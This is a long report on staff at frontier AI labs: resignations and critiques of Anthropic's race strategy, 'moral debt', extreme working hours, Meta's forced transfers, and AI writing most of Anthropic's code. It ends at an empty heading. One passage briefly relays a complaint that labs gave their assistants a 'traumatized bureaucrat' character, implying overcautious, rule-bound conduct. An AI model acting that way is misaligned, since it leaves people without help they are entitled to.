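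Zarkesh's most original point is that Anthropic has an interest in continuing to distrust its competitors, because it uses that distrust to justify its speed. If its staff came to think better of OpenAI, they would find their own acceleration harder to defend on safety grounds. Zarkesh felt this pressure himself, because he had been proud of his work and every sign that a rival shared Anthropic's concerns made it harder to dismiss the thought that the work had done harm. He called the culture a "hive mind" while he was there, according to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), a Chinese news report on the letter. But he noticed how far he had been rationalising only after he left and had hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media.

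Zarkesh's main example of a misjudged rival is OpenAI, which recently decided to publish its models' perplexity losses. These figures measure how well a model predicts text. Labs normally guard them closely because a series of them shows how quickly a lab's models are improving. Zarkesh considered the disclosure an olive branch, because labs that wanted to slow down together would need some shared measure of progress. Amodei gave it one sentence in an essay, which Zarkesh found dismissive.

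But Amodei's suspicion may have been justified. Zarkesh concedes that OpenAI might expect to benefit from a rule based on this measure, and that the measure is only a rough guide to how much harm a model can do. Anthropic's founders also knew Sam Altman from their years at OpenAI, and distrust that comes from experience isn't a bias. It would help to know how Anthropic's staff see Google DeepMind, with which the founders had no such quarrel. If they distrust whichever lab is closest behind them, the need to lead is probably shaping their opinion.

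### Moral debt

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024, had been in touch with people at Anthropic since its founding and kept hearing the same plan. The company would gather a great deal of power and become a player that others had to take seriously, then use its power and credibility to do good, for instance by promoting sensible regulation. Kokotajlo calls this "moral debt", because the company gathers power by advancing technology that it considers dangerous, so it does harm now and promises to make up for it later. He was one of eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind whom New York Magazine interviewed for an article on 5 October 2026. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026) summarised the interviews for Chinese readers.

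A lab that races now and plans to be cautious later also decides when to start being cautious. Using its lead for caution seems premature while a rival is close behind, and at the frontier a rival nearly always is. The lead may also be too short to allow much caution. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, infers from Anthropic's behaviour that the company means to race to the most capable AI it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month, which would be too little time for careful work to justify years of racing.

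Anthropic has done some of the good it had postponed. Zarkesh credits it with bringing in outside evaluators, delaying its next frontier pretraining run and moving a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety. These steps are recent, however, and nobody knows yet whether Anthropic would stick to the delay if a competitor released a strong model.

Jeff Wu spent six years at OpenAI, including a period on the team that studied how to control superintelligence, then moved to Anthropic in 2024 and later left. He told New York Magazine that OpenAI stressed the enormous benefits of AI and therefore felt it had to play down the most extreme risks. Anthropic, he said, stressed the risks and needed a story in which its competitors were evil. In that story, Anthropic had to press on because OpenAI and China were irresponsible. By his account, both companies concluded that they should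 build more powerful models.

Wu's contrast raises a difficulty for the view that belief drives the race. If hope and fear lead to the same decision, perhaps neither is responsible for it. Chinese researchers with few opinions about long-term risk build strong models too, so a race doesn't require a story about saving the world. Belief may matter more through the people it recruits. Some of Anthropic's early staff had the skill to build frontier models but seriously feared doing so. An argument that persuaded them to build instead of object could have made a large difference, even if money and competition were the main causes of the race.

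In *Anthropic are the Good Guys*, former Anthropic employee Vendrov (2026) describes an organisation that gathers power on the condition that it looks like the good guys, or at least no worse than Altman. He doesn't accuse anyone of faking, and says staff have made serious sacrifices to look good to each other, to the thinkers they admire and to history. But he thinks an organisation of thousands can coordinate only around a very simple message, and that Anthropic's is too simple to tell people what doing good requires.

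He also writes that Anthropic's policy team, when he was there, explicitly aimed to become the American government's most trusted adviser on AI. He considers this a bid for a share of state power, whatever the advisers tell themselves. Like Karen Hao, he compares AI companies with empires that excuse their conduct by pointing to a worse enemy. The standard he describes is loose, because a company that only has to be better than its rivals can behave worse whenever they do. He acknowledges that his account of Anthropic's founding, in which the founders decide in a tent at a desert festival that nobody else can do it, is imaginary. His account of the policy team is first-hand and deserves more weight.

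### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years doing pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he wrote that neither was acting responsibly. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduced his post that evening. In it, Coxon wrote that the two companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) reported that the post had 159 million views within about two days. Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, had until then understood why most people dismissed such warnings as fantasy.

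According to Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, Coxon thought Anthropic was racing to get there first because it believed it was the only responsible lab. This is a critic's version of the must-lead argument, and it came nearly three months before Zarkesh's letter.

When he started at OpenAI in 2023, the job felt much like other mathematical research, and he thought he could leave the philosophy and strategy to other people. By the time he left, he was scared of the model Anthropic was about to train, or at least of the one after it. He told NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) that AI was improving very quickly and that nobody yet knew how to control it safely or whether they would find out in time.

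A conversation with Anthropic's head of research about the company's plans for the next year convinced Coxon to resign. He recalled that some of the people involved no longer expected government regulation to arrive in time and had even less hope of international cooperation. He had assumed that all of society would be dealing with superintelligence once it was close. He knew he didn't want to take part and would probably tell people why he was leaving, but he had no idea what to do after that.

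The pessimism he encountered may be accurate and still make matters worse. A lab that expects no agreement will put its effort into winning, and rivals who see this will expect no agreement either. Zarkesh similarly criticises Anthropic's attitude to OpenAI and China as dogmatic and hawkish.

Researchers had resigned with such warnings before, but this time important staff who were still at Anthropic publicly backed the warning, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Evan Hubinger, one of the company's leading alignment researchers, gave his own estimate of the danger. A few hours before Coxon's post, OpenAI's vice-president of research, Aidan Clark, had written that he was wondering for the first time whether things were moving too fast, though he wasn't sure. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026)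 presented the two statements together.

Critics objected that Coxon barely knew Anthropic. Accounts of how long he was there differ, and readers could easily mistake the three years mentioned in his post for three years at Anthropic. According to 不懂经, he joined in May 2026 and left four months later. Four months is a short time to judge the motives of a company with about 5,000 employees. His short stay matters less for his fear of the technology, which came from three years of helping to build it at two leading labs. Zarkesh, who was at Anthropic for nearly two years, describes the company's motives similarly, although he wrote after Coxon's resignation had become famous and may have been influenced by it.

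In those four months, Coxon saw staff argue at length in writing and readily move to duller or lower-status jobs when the mission required it. They called themselves "ants". At OpenAI, by contrast, Calvin French-Owen saw problems go untouched because no researcher found them interesting. A company whose staff willingly do dull work for the mission will probably build better models, so their altruism can speed up the AI development that worries them.

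The arguments at Anthropic also stayed friendly. Coxon said that if both sides were polite enough, you could tell someone they were about to bring the world to ruin, and then you would both hang up the Zoom call. Kokotajlo found OpenAI's leaders similarly calm, and said they were very good at listening to everyone and agreeing, but then did nothing. On this evidence, openly discussing a danger may even make it easier to carry on with the work, because people who have had a fair hearing have less to be angry about.

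Two departures in February 2026 had less to do with the race. Mrinank Sharma, who had led a team at Anthropic working on safeguards against misuse, thanked his colleagues and praised their sincerity in his letter *Why I Left Anthropic* (Sharma, 2026). He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, both in himself and in the company. Zoë Hitzig, an economist at OpenAI, resigned in the same week and wrote in the New York Times that she objected to OpenAI's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Her complaint was about an ordinary commercial temptation, which can be explained without reference to sincere belief.

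### Ivan Vendrov's doubts

In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov recalls a stage at which an employee has doubts and talks himself out of them. People usually write resignation letters later, once they have made up their minds. Vendrov held a junior role at Anthropic from October 2022 to May 2023, in an office of about forty people.

By November he wasn't very motivated. He had expected to help decide how Anthropic's models could do good, but others had already made most of the decisions, and the company was pursuing dull uses such as automating customer support. The revenue would help it raise more money for bigger models and more research. This was the same logic of moral debt, seen from a junior employee's position. He also couldn't see how the company's work on making assistants helpful, honest and harmless would carry over to far more powerful systems.

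He weighed these doubts against his colleagues' brilliance, their leaders' openness to criticism and the company's habit of testing its ideas by experiment. He knew from earlier research that he was too fond of his own grand theories, so he told himself to be more open-minded and suppressed his doubts.

In December, during a trip to the opera, a friend told him he was obviously unhappy, and he agreed. He felt intuitively that Anthropic wasn't doing what mattered, but he couldn't win any of the arguments, so he concluded that he needed to work harder and find better arguments. Nobody had told him to keep quiet, but he was arguing with people who had thought about these questions for years, and he had accepted that a doubt didn't count until he could defend it.

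Some of his doubts could never have met that standard, and probably would not have won him an argument with a colleague. One night he lay awake over a tweet asking why Anthropic and OpenAI had both given their assistants the character of a "traumatized bureaucrat". He thought it was because companies and governments wanted that. He wrote in his journal that he didn't know why this was bad, but that it was.

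He also records how people learned which reasons for working there were acceptable. At lunch someone remarked that they had all come because they were worried about existential risk. A teammate said that some of them just thought the technology was cool, and there was an awkward pause before the subject changed. After the company brought in a sushi chef one evening, a co-founder wrote on Slack that it set the wrong tone because they weren't there to get rich. He said he would have preferred rice and beans. Gideon Kunda would have called this normative control, though the co-founder was probably sincere. The teammate's answer also shows that Anthropic employed people with other motives even at that size.

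Vendrov warns readers not to take his memoir as a description of Anthropic. He wrote down very little at the time, so the dialogue gives only the gist, and he changed some personal details. He also chose emotionally intense moments, partly because he remembers them best and partly because describing them does not break the spirit of his confidentiality agreements. Readers therefore learn how it felt to lose the arguments but hardly anything about what was argued, so they can't judge whether he deserved to lose.

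There are other reasons for caution about Vendrov's account. When he started the job, a long relationship had just ended and he was still somewhat burned out from his start-up, so Anthropic may not have caused all of his unhappiness. He published the memoir on the same day as his essay about Anthropic's pursuit of power, and the essay's thesis may have influenced which memories seemed important. People also sometimes learn that they are wrong by losing an argument. The boring plan to earn revenue did pay for the research and political influence that Anthropic has today, even if Vendrov now doubts that the company should have so much influence.

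### Would the race have happened anyway?

The usual defence is that the other labs would not have stopped. OpenAI and DeepMind were pursuing AGI before Anthropic existed, and OpenAI released ChatGPT while Anthropic was still holding Claude back. Without Anthropic, there would very probably still have been a race, with one fewer careful competitor.

The race might have been slower without Anthropic, though. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic sped it up by advancing the frontier and putting pressure on OpenAI and Google. He adds that it helped Chinese companies, which can distil its models by training their own on the answers. They could have distilled OpenAI's models instead, so Anthropic's contribution is smaller than it looks. Still, a careful lab that brings dangerous AI forward by six months does good overall only if its care is worth more than the six months of preparation everyone else loses,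 and nobody can measure either with much confidence.

The defence has better evidence on norms. Amodei argues that safety practices spread from leading developers to the rest. CA23 considers Anthropic's strategy deeply flawed but accepts that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, and that commercial success gives it more influence over policy. These concessions are stronger evidence than Amodei's testimony because they come from a critic. Zarkesh agrees that Anthropic has set important precedents but thinks it is hard to lead by example after alienating the people you hoped to influence. But if rivals are copying Anthropic's practices, they can't be entirely alienated.

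Success of this kind weakens the must-lead argument. The more OpenAI and Google come to resemble Anthropic, the less the world gains from having Anthropic in front. Someone who wanted Anthropic to lead because its rivals were careless should care less about its lead as they improve. If staff instead raise the standard for what counts as responsible each time a competitor meets it, Zarkesh's diagnosis is probably right.

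Winning the race also protects nobody unless the winner can control superintelligence. Many people at the labs fear both that the wrong people will control AI and that nobody will. The first fear is a reason to move quickly and the second is a reason not to, so someone with both fears can always find a respectable reason to continue.

Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic can be the best of the available companies and still not be good enough. He agrees with Anthropic's *Core views* that a careful lab's value depends on how hard the safety problems turn out to be.

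A person can also accept the defence and take precautions against distortions in their own reasoning. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *leaving open philanthropy going to anthropic*, planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value, though he recognised that some distortion might remain. A commenter fairly asked why he was taking shares when his job might require him to judge that a model was unsafe. Companies find it even harder than employees to make sure they can afford to stop.

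### What the four accounts predict

Much of the evidence fits more than one account. The view that the mission guides the work and the view that sincere belief drives the race give similar descriptions of most of what staff feel, but they differ on what a lab does when caution would mean losing the lead. The view that the talk serves the companies is also hard to test by looking at what staff privately believe, because sincere warnings can serve a company as well as cynical ones.

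| | The mission guides the work | Ordinary technology companies | The talk serves the companies | Sincere belief drives the race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hours** | Long, including on safety work with no launch date | Long before launches, as at other start-ups | Longer where managers appeal to the mission | Long by choice, and longer when a rival gets close |
| **Pay** | Many accept less to work at a lab they trust | Staff follow the best offer | Warnings and promises help raise the value of staff's shares | Staff want the company to be rich so that it can lead |
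| **Private expectations** | Match public statements | Vary widely and rarely affect the work | Calmer than public warnings, if leaders exaggerate | As fearful as public warnings, with most distrust directed at rivals |
| **Dissent** | Staff cite the mission against managers and sometimes win | Mostly about workload, products and careers | Companies welcome warnings about AI more than criticism of themselves | Frank and friendly, but rarely slows anything down |
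| **Safety practice** | Delays releases even when this is costly | Does what customers and the law require | Strongest where outsiders can see it | Serious until it threatens the lead |

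## Working hours and control over one's own work

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed trials of a four-day, 32-hour week, but some of the people who build AI report working two or three times as long. The proposal was in a 13-page paper of policy ideas for a world approaching superintelligence. According to NDTV's *OpenAI proposes a four-day work week to share AI productivity gains*, governments would encourage employers and unions to try the shorter week at full pay for a limited time. If output and service held up, employers would turn the saved hours into a permanently shorter week, paid time off or both. OpenAI described its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the web page that introduces the paper.

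### What staff say about their hours

*Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs harder* (TechSpot, 2026) summarises interviews that the BBC published on 10 August 2026 with current and former workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. Some at OpenAI and Anthropic said that a sprint could last for weeks and take more than 90 hours a week. A former technical employee of OpenAI said they had worked at least 70 hours most weeks, going in at weekends to catch up or make sure nothing had broken. They also described regular "crisis meetings" and "super cut-throat" reviews after which people could suddenly lose their jobs. OpenAI and Anthropic did not answer the BBC's questions.

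The former employee also said that OpenAI had not tried a four-day week while they were there. Allwork.Space's *AI Promised A Four-Day Workweek* (2026) presented this as OpenAI failing to take its own advice, but the person left in 2025, before OpenAI published the proposal. The proposal also assumes that AI reduces the amount of routine work, whereas a lab racing its rivals can always find more to do. Still, the question in the title of Dellinger's *If AI Helps People Work Less, Why Are AI Lab Employees Working So Much?* (2026) is fair, because the labs were among the first heavy users of AI tools and should have noticed early if the tools shortened the working week by themselves. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, has said that employees should use the time AI saves to do more work. According to TechSpot, he called a request for extra days off "very dumb".

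The *Wall Street Journal* had found similar hours ten months earlier, but happier people. Its article *AI workers are putting in 100-hour weeks in tech arms race* (Olson and Bobrowsky, 2025) described a core group of researchers and executives, at companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, who worked 80 to 100 hours a week. Many compared the work to being at war. Josh Batson, a research scientist at Anthropic, no longer had time for social media, and the only similar thrill he got was from reading colleagues' theories and experiments on Slack. He said they were trying to "speedrun 20 years of scientific progress in two years". PYMNTS's *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams* recounts that many of these people felt worn down and missed their families and friends, but repeatedly said they kept these hours by choice.

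The two reports have opposite biases. Batson spoke under his own name while employed by Anthropic, so he had reason to sound enthusiastic, whereas the former OpenAI employee spoke anonymously and had already left. Since they describe much the same week, some people at the labs probably do work this much. But neither report is a survey, and journalists writing about overwork look for overworked people. Axios' *Overwork is so back* (2025) noted that the 100-hour weeks seemed limited to a small group of highly paid experts. Comparisons with time diaries also show that people who report very long weeks tend to overestimate their hours. These figures are therefore weak evidence about the hours of a typical employee at Anthropic or OpenAI, who may well work in sales or customer support.

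At Google DeepMind, the researcher Madhavi Sewak told the *Journal* that everyone was "working all the time" and that there seemed to be no natural stopping point. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had told staff working on its Gemini models that 60 hours a week was the "sweet spot" of productivity. He didn't order them to work those hours, but most would have understood that he wanted them to. In *The Pulse #142*, an issue of his newsletter for software engineers, Orosz (2025) quotes an xAI engineer who said the team was "grinding in the office day and night". The quote doesn't include a number of hours, but it is consistent with Elon Musk's demands at Twitter, where he told staff in November 2022 to commit to "long hours at high intensity" or leave.

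### Start-ups and the 996 schedule

Some smaller AI companies, which people often confuse with the frontier labs, have adopted "996", which means working from 9am to 9pm, six days a week. The schedule was common at Chinese technology companies until the authorities declared it illegal in 2021. Nolan (2025) reported in *Some Silicon Valley AI startups are asking employees to adopt China's outlawed '996'* that it had spread to the San Francisco Bay Area. Some employers there make it compulsory or use it to filter applicants, according to KQED's *Hustle Culture is Back in Silicon Valley*.

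Orosz gives several examples, mostly companies that sell software tools and do not train frontier models. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, expected staff to work more than 80 hours a week. After it acquired another start-up, Windsurf, Cognition's chief executive acknowledged that Windsurf's staff hadn't expected to join such a company, and wrote that many of his colleagues "literally live where we work". The founder of Icon, which makes advertisements, said he hired only top engineers "with no life" and asked why anyone would work six days when they could work seven.

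The former OpenAI employee's usual week was about as long as a 996 week, which is 72 hours, and a sprint at OpenAI or Anthropic is longer. Staff at the labs describe hours that result from deadlines, reviews and their own ambition, whereas a start-up like Cognition announces the hours it expects and applicants can decide whether to accept them. A small company without a famous model may have to make this demand openly because, unlike the labs, it can't rely on staff to work such hours unasked.

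One start-up in Orosz's list, Lovable, borrows the labs' self-narrative. Its product builds apps from a written description, and it wasn't trying to build AGI, but it told applicants to expect long hours "with AGI timelines approaching". This is a fairly clear case of grand talk about AI helping an employer get more work out of people. But founders evidently don't need AGI to justify such hours, since Icon demanded seven days a week to make advertisements.

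### What makes the hours so long

The most obvious cause of long hours at the labs is the race to release better models. OpenAI's "code red" in December 2025 shows how a competitor can also change what staff work on. According to Fortune (2025), Altman's memo warned staff to expect "rough vibes" and told them to refocus over the coming weeks, even though ChatGPT was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. OpenAI postponed advertising and shopping features that it was counting on for revenue, and to a lesser extent its work on AI agents. If staff at OpenAI work through the weekend to stay a month ahead, staff at Google have a reason to do the same. Staff at both labs then lose their weekends and both labs move faster, but neither gains on the other.

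Computing power adds to the pressure because it is scarce and expensive. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent roughly $49 million a day on computing and infrastructure, nearly three times what it spent on personnel. Part of that pays for serving customers, but an idle cluster of chips still costs far more than overtime. A researcher whose turn on the chips comes on a Friday evening has a strong reason to stay. Teams also compete for computing power. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that his safety team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

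The shortage can also affect people who don't build models. Amin Shali, an engineer who left Google in May 2026, told the BBC that the company had moved processors and memory to AI projects and that its internal engineering systems were failing more often. He said engineers on other teams often had to work through the night to deal with the problems. This is one person's account of Google in general, not Google DeepMind. Google declined to comment. If he is right, some engineers are working nights because of an AI race that they aren't part of and don't find exciting.

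Large training runs can also need attention outside office hours. Meta reported in its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models that 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips had 419 unexpected interruptions, roughly one every three hours. Software handled nearly all of them, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times, but nobody knew in advance which three, so someone always had to be reachable. Research is also harder to finish than a product feature, because a successful experiment usually suggests several more. Sewak said she didn't want to let ideas go unexplored when she knew it was "a competition against time".

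Orosz thinks the deepest cause of the long hours is the belief that the next few years will decide everything. Many people in AI expect the first company to reach AGI to use it to improve itself and dominate the industry permanently. Orosz doubts this, but someone who believes it will see a free weekend as a serious loss and the long hours as temporary. However, the expected end keeps being pushed back. In August 2025, Orosz was already asking whether a pace meant for a few months could last for years. Models have improved a lot since then, but the BBC's interviews suggest that the sprints continue.

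Better tools haven't clearly shortened working hours. Neil Thompson, who studies innovation at MIT, told the BBC that introducing AI tools and checking that they work could take up whatever time they saved. A November analysis of 9,140 office workers by ActivTrak, which sells employee-monitoring software, found that those who used AI worked longer days, according to Tech Times' *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026). But this may simply be because the busiest people are the most likely to use AI.

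### Are the hours chosen?

If the researchers in the *Journal*'s article say they choose their hours, the simplest explanation is that they do. They find the work fascinating, and other employers would gladly hire them. A retired programmer told Orosz that she and her friends had worked the same hours in the 1970s because computers were new and exciting.

Normative control, or managing people through their beliefs, makes it difficult to judge whether staff freely choose to work long hours. Staff can truthfully say they wanted to work late and still not know whether the company helped create that desire. A manager may create it unintentionally by sending enthusiastic messages at midnight.

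Comparison with colleagues can also make people work longer than they want to. Everyone on a team might prefer to work 50 hours a week, but if their reviews compare them with one another, anyone who works 50 while the rest work 70 will look uncommitted, so they all work 70. Each of them could truthfully say that nobody forced them, though they would all be better off with a rule limiting everyone's hours. The "cut-throat" reviews at OpenAI could have this effect even on people who loved their jobs.

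Hiring further hides the problem, because it leaves an office staffed only by people who chose the long hours. Orosz points out that very long hours put off people with family duties, a long commute or a life outside work. Those who remain are either the most willing to work long hours or have someone at home to do everything else. Calvin French-Owen could join the Codex sprint with a newborn because his partner did most of the childcare.

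People who change jobs offer better evidence, because their hours can be compared between employers. The former OpenAI employee now works at another AI start-up, usually for 50 to 60 hours a week, except during sprints. If the extra 10 to 20 hours at OpenAI had come purely from love of the work, the person would probably have kept working them. But this is only one case, and the person may have moved in order to slow down. The labs could learn much more by checking whether people who work 45 hours a week get promoted as often as equally productive colleagues who work 70.

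Staff describe their long hours as chosen and connect them with rivals, which fits fairly well with the view that sincere belief drives the race. But the worst weeks come before launches, so the view that the labs behave like ordinary companies fits the evidence about as well. The hours of alignment researchers with no launch date would be more informative. If they also work 80 hours a week, the mission probably accounts for a good part of the workload.

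### How Meta drafted its engineers

Staff can love long hours when they choose the problem, as researchers at OpenAI often could in French-Owen's time. Meta took that choice away from thousands of engineers in 2026. In March it set up a unit called Applied AI to help build agents that write code and do other complex tasks. The unit's head, Maher Saba, invited volunteers. In April he wrote that Meta was moving its strongest engineers there and that "the transfers aren't optional", according to Reuters' *Meta transfers top engineers into new AI tooling team* (2026). Engineers who had always picked their own teams began calling themselves draftees.

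Refusing a transfer to AI work at Meta was risky. A former employee told the BBC, "You can't say no – or if you do, you have to quit." Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026) reports that on 18 May, Meta's head of personnel told staff that 7,000 people would move to AI work, and that she believed this would make work "more rewarding". Two days later Meta laid off a tenth of its employees. The Star's *Meta lays out details of May 20 restructuring in internal document* (2026) reports that the layoffs and transfers together affected about 20% of the workforce.

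Many of the draftees labelled data or invented coding puzzles that Meta's models couldn't yet solve. The State of AI points out that contractors do the same kind of work for a fraction of the pay. One draftee told *Wired* that the unit was "literally the gulag" and that "you have zero purpose in life all of a sudden". The gulag comparison is absurd for engineers on Silicon Valley salaries, and the Kenyan workers who read descriptions of child abuse for less than $2 an hour had much more to complain about. The remark about purpose explains the anger better, because these engineers were used to having their judgement matter and were suddenly supplying data for the models instead.

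The draftees also lost some control over how they worked. Meta tracked keystrokes and mouse clicks to collect training data, and counted the use of AI tools in performance reviews, so engineers ran the tools needlessly to look productive. The Next Web's *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (2026) reports that some teams had close to 50 people per manager. Having so few managers evidently didn't make staff feel freer. Tronco's *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks* (2026) reports that by September Meta was asking engineers in one AI division whether they would like to lead teams again.

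Bosworth admitted to staff that the reorganisation had been "atrocious" and that morale was close to the worst he had seen in 20 years. In late June Meta changed the policy to give employees more choice, though many had already moved. Employees revolted partly because they resented the draft. A Reuters investigation, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), found that they also believed Meta wanted to replace them with AI, and that executives had discussed cutting many teams by as much as 60%.

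Most draftees came from Meta's product, infrastructure and security teams, so their experience says little about the star researchers whom Zuckerberg had recruited at enormous expense. At Anthropic, by contrast, Jacob Coxon saw people move to duller jobs because they believed the mission required it, with a willingness that Meta could not get by giving orders. The comparison is imperfect, since Anthropic's staff had joined to build AI and were not watching a tenth of their colleagues lose their jobs. Anthropic's staff were not necessarily freer, either. A draftee at Meta knew exactly whom to blame, whereas someone at Anthropic who resents a dull job may first question her own commitment to the mission.

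Meta's engineers could leave for competitors. Orosz (2026) wrote in *Why is Meta destroying its engineering organization?* that Meta had previously trusted its engineers to do good work and decide what was important. In August his newsletter, *The Pragmatic Engineer*, reported that Meta was offering large share grants to senior engineers who resigned to join Google, Anthropic or OpenAI, although it had not previously made counteroffers. The newsletter's *The Pulse* describes a long-serving engineer whom Meta had forced onto a data-labelling team. The engineer decided to resign even though Google offered less than Meta was paying.

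## Building systems that do the staff's own jobs

The engineers Meta drafted into its Applied AI unit believed the company wanted to replace them with AI. Some engineers at Anthropic, who joined to build AI, expect much the same for themselves. One said it felt like "coming to work every day to put myself out of a job".

### Anthropic's study of its own engineers

The remark comes from a study, *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025). In August 2025 Saffron Huang and six colleagues surveyed 132 of the company's engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. They also analysed 200,000 transcripts of staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in February and August 2025.

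Respondents estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and that it made them 50% more productive, up from 20%. They thought 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise, such as building small tools or tidying up old code. Yet more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0 to 20% of their work to it. Some may have taken the phrase to mean no checking and others only light checking. In the transcripts, Claude took about 21 actions in a row without human help in August, up from about 10 in February.

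Anthropic surveyed its own staff about its own product, and the answers weren't anonymous, because the first item on the form, *Claude at Work Survey*, asks for the respondent's name. About half the respondents had answered a Slack post, which was likely to attract people with strong opinions about Claude. People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial by the non-profit METR, experienced programmers thought the tools of the time had made them about 20% faster, when they had actually become 19% slower. Huang and colleagues acknowledge these problems. Their best check on the estimates is that engineers merged 67% more changes per day after the company adopted Claude Code, though this doesn't show how valuable the changes were.

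The complaints are more credible than the productivity estimates, because staff made them to an employer that sells the product. Several engineers said they were losing skills. An engineer who fixes a difficult bug by hand reads a lot of unrelated code and learns how the system works, but misses this when Claude goes straight to the problem. One person worried more about supervision than about their own ability, because checking Claude's code takes the same skills that people lose by letting Claude write it. A few solved some problems without AI to maintain their skills.

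Staff also took questions to Claude that they used to ask each other. A senior engineer found it sad that junior people came to him less often, although he thought they got better answers and learned faster. Another, who had been programming for 25 years, called the change "the end of an era". Others found that they didn't miss writing code and had only ever liked what they could do with it. One of them dismissed the worry about getting rusty because they didn't expect programming to go back to the way it was.

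### How much of the code AI writes

The models in that study are now well over a year old. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. An AI-generated news item, 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), reports that Anthropic's revised share prospectus gives a figure of more than 90% for September 2026.

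The share of code that AI writes depends heavily on what is counted. In 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI was already writing 90% of the code at Anthropic. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, put the share of merged lines nearer 50%. That share could approach 90% only if the count included scripts that someone runs once and throws away. Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics*, an announcement for customers, counts all code written with Claude Code's "assistance", which could include code that a person mostly wrote.

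| Date | AI's share of Anthropic's code | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Low single digits | Merged code | *When AI builds itself* |
| Late 2025 | About 50% | Merged lines | Redwood Research |
| January 2026 | 70–90% | Code written with Claude Code's help | Anthropic |
| May 2026 | Over 80% | Merged lines | *When AI builds itself* |
| September 2026 | Over 90% | Contributions to the codebase | 金融界 |

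The amount of code per engineer is harder to interpret. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The prospectus figure for the third quarter is more than 45 times the 2024 level. If the two figures measure the same thing, code output per engineer rose more than fivefold in three months, and it's hard to believe that engineers' usefulness rose that much. Anthropic wrote in June that even the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI, and the company thought that was somewhat high too.

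Google and OpenAI have made similar statements. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. In April 2025 he told them the share was well over 30%. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that nearly all its engineers used Codex and that they were merging 70% more changes a week. These figures are too old to compare with Anthropic's latest. All three companies also sell coding tools, so high figures advertise their products as well as describing how their staff work. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, saw "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in Anthropic's June article.

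### Who has lost work so far

Staff at Anthropic talk about making themselves unnecessary, but so far applicants have been the most affected. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the company's second study of itself, found that junior staff made up a smaller share of its technical hires than before. According to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), a Chinese report on the study, that share fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026. The company roughly tripled in size over the past year, and its total number of technical jobs kept growing. In an April survey, about a third of Anthropic's machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI.

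AI may not explain the whole fall. A company as rich and famous as Anthropic can attract experienced engineers who might not have considered it three years ago, and it would probably have hired more of them anyway. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), outside researchers also questioned the study's motives and framing, when the company was expected to go public soon. But the managers' answers are specific enough to suggest that AI was at least part of the cause.

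In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, software engineer Hochstein (2026) found the trend unsurprising and depressing, because an industry that stops hiring juniors will eventually run out of seniors. Anthropic can ignore this for a while by hiring seniors that other companies trained.

Existing staff have mostly changed jobs instead of losing them. One team used to write short pieces of text for Anthropic's website, including the greetings on Claude's home page. In spring 2026 the team began using AI to write them and moved to improving Claude by writing prompts and tests for it, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recounts in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*. Staff can joke about automating themselves more easily because the company is growing fast enough to find them other work, and they might stop joking if that growth stopped.

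### Why the work doesn't shrink

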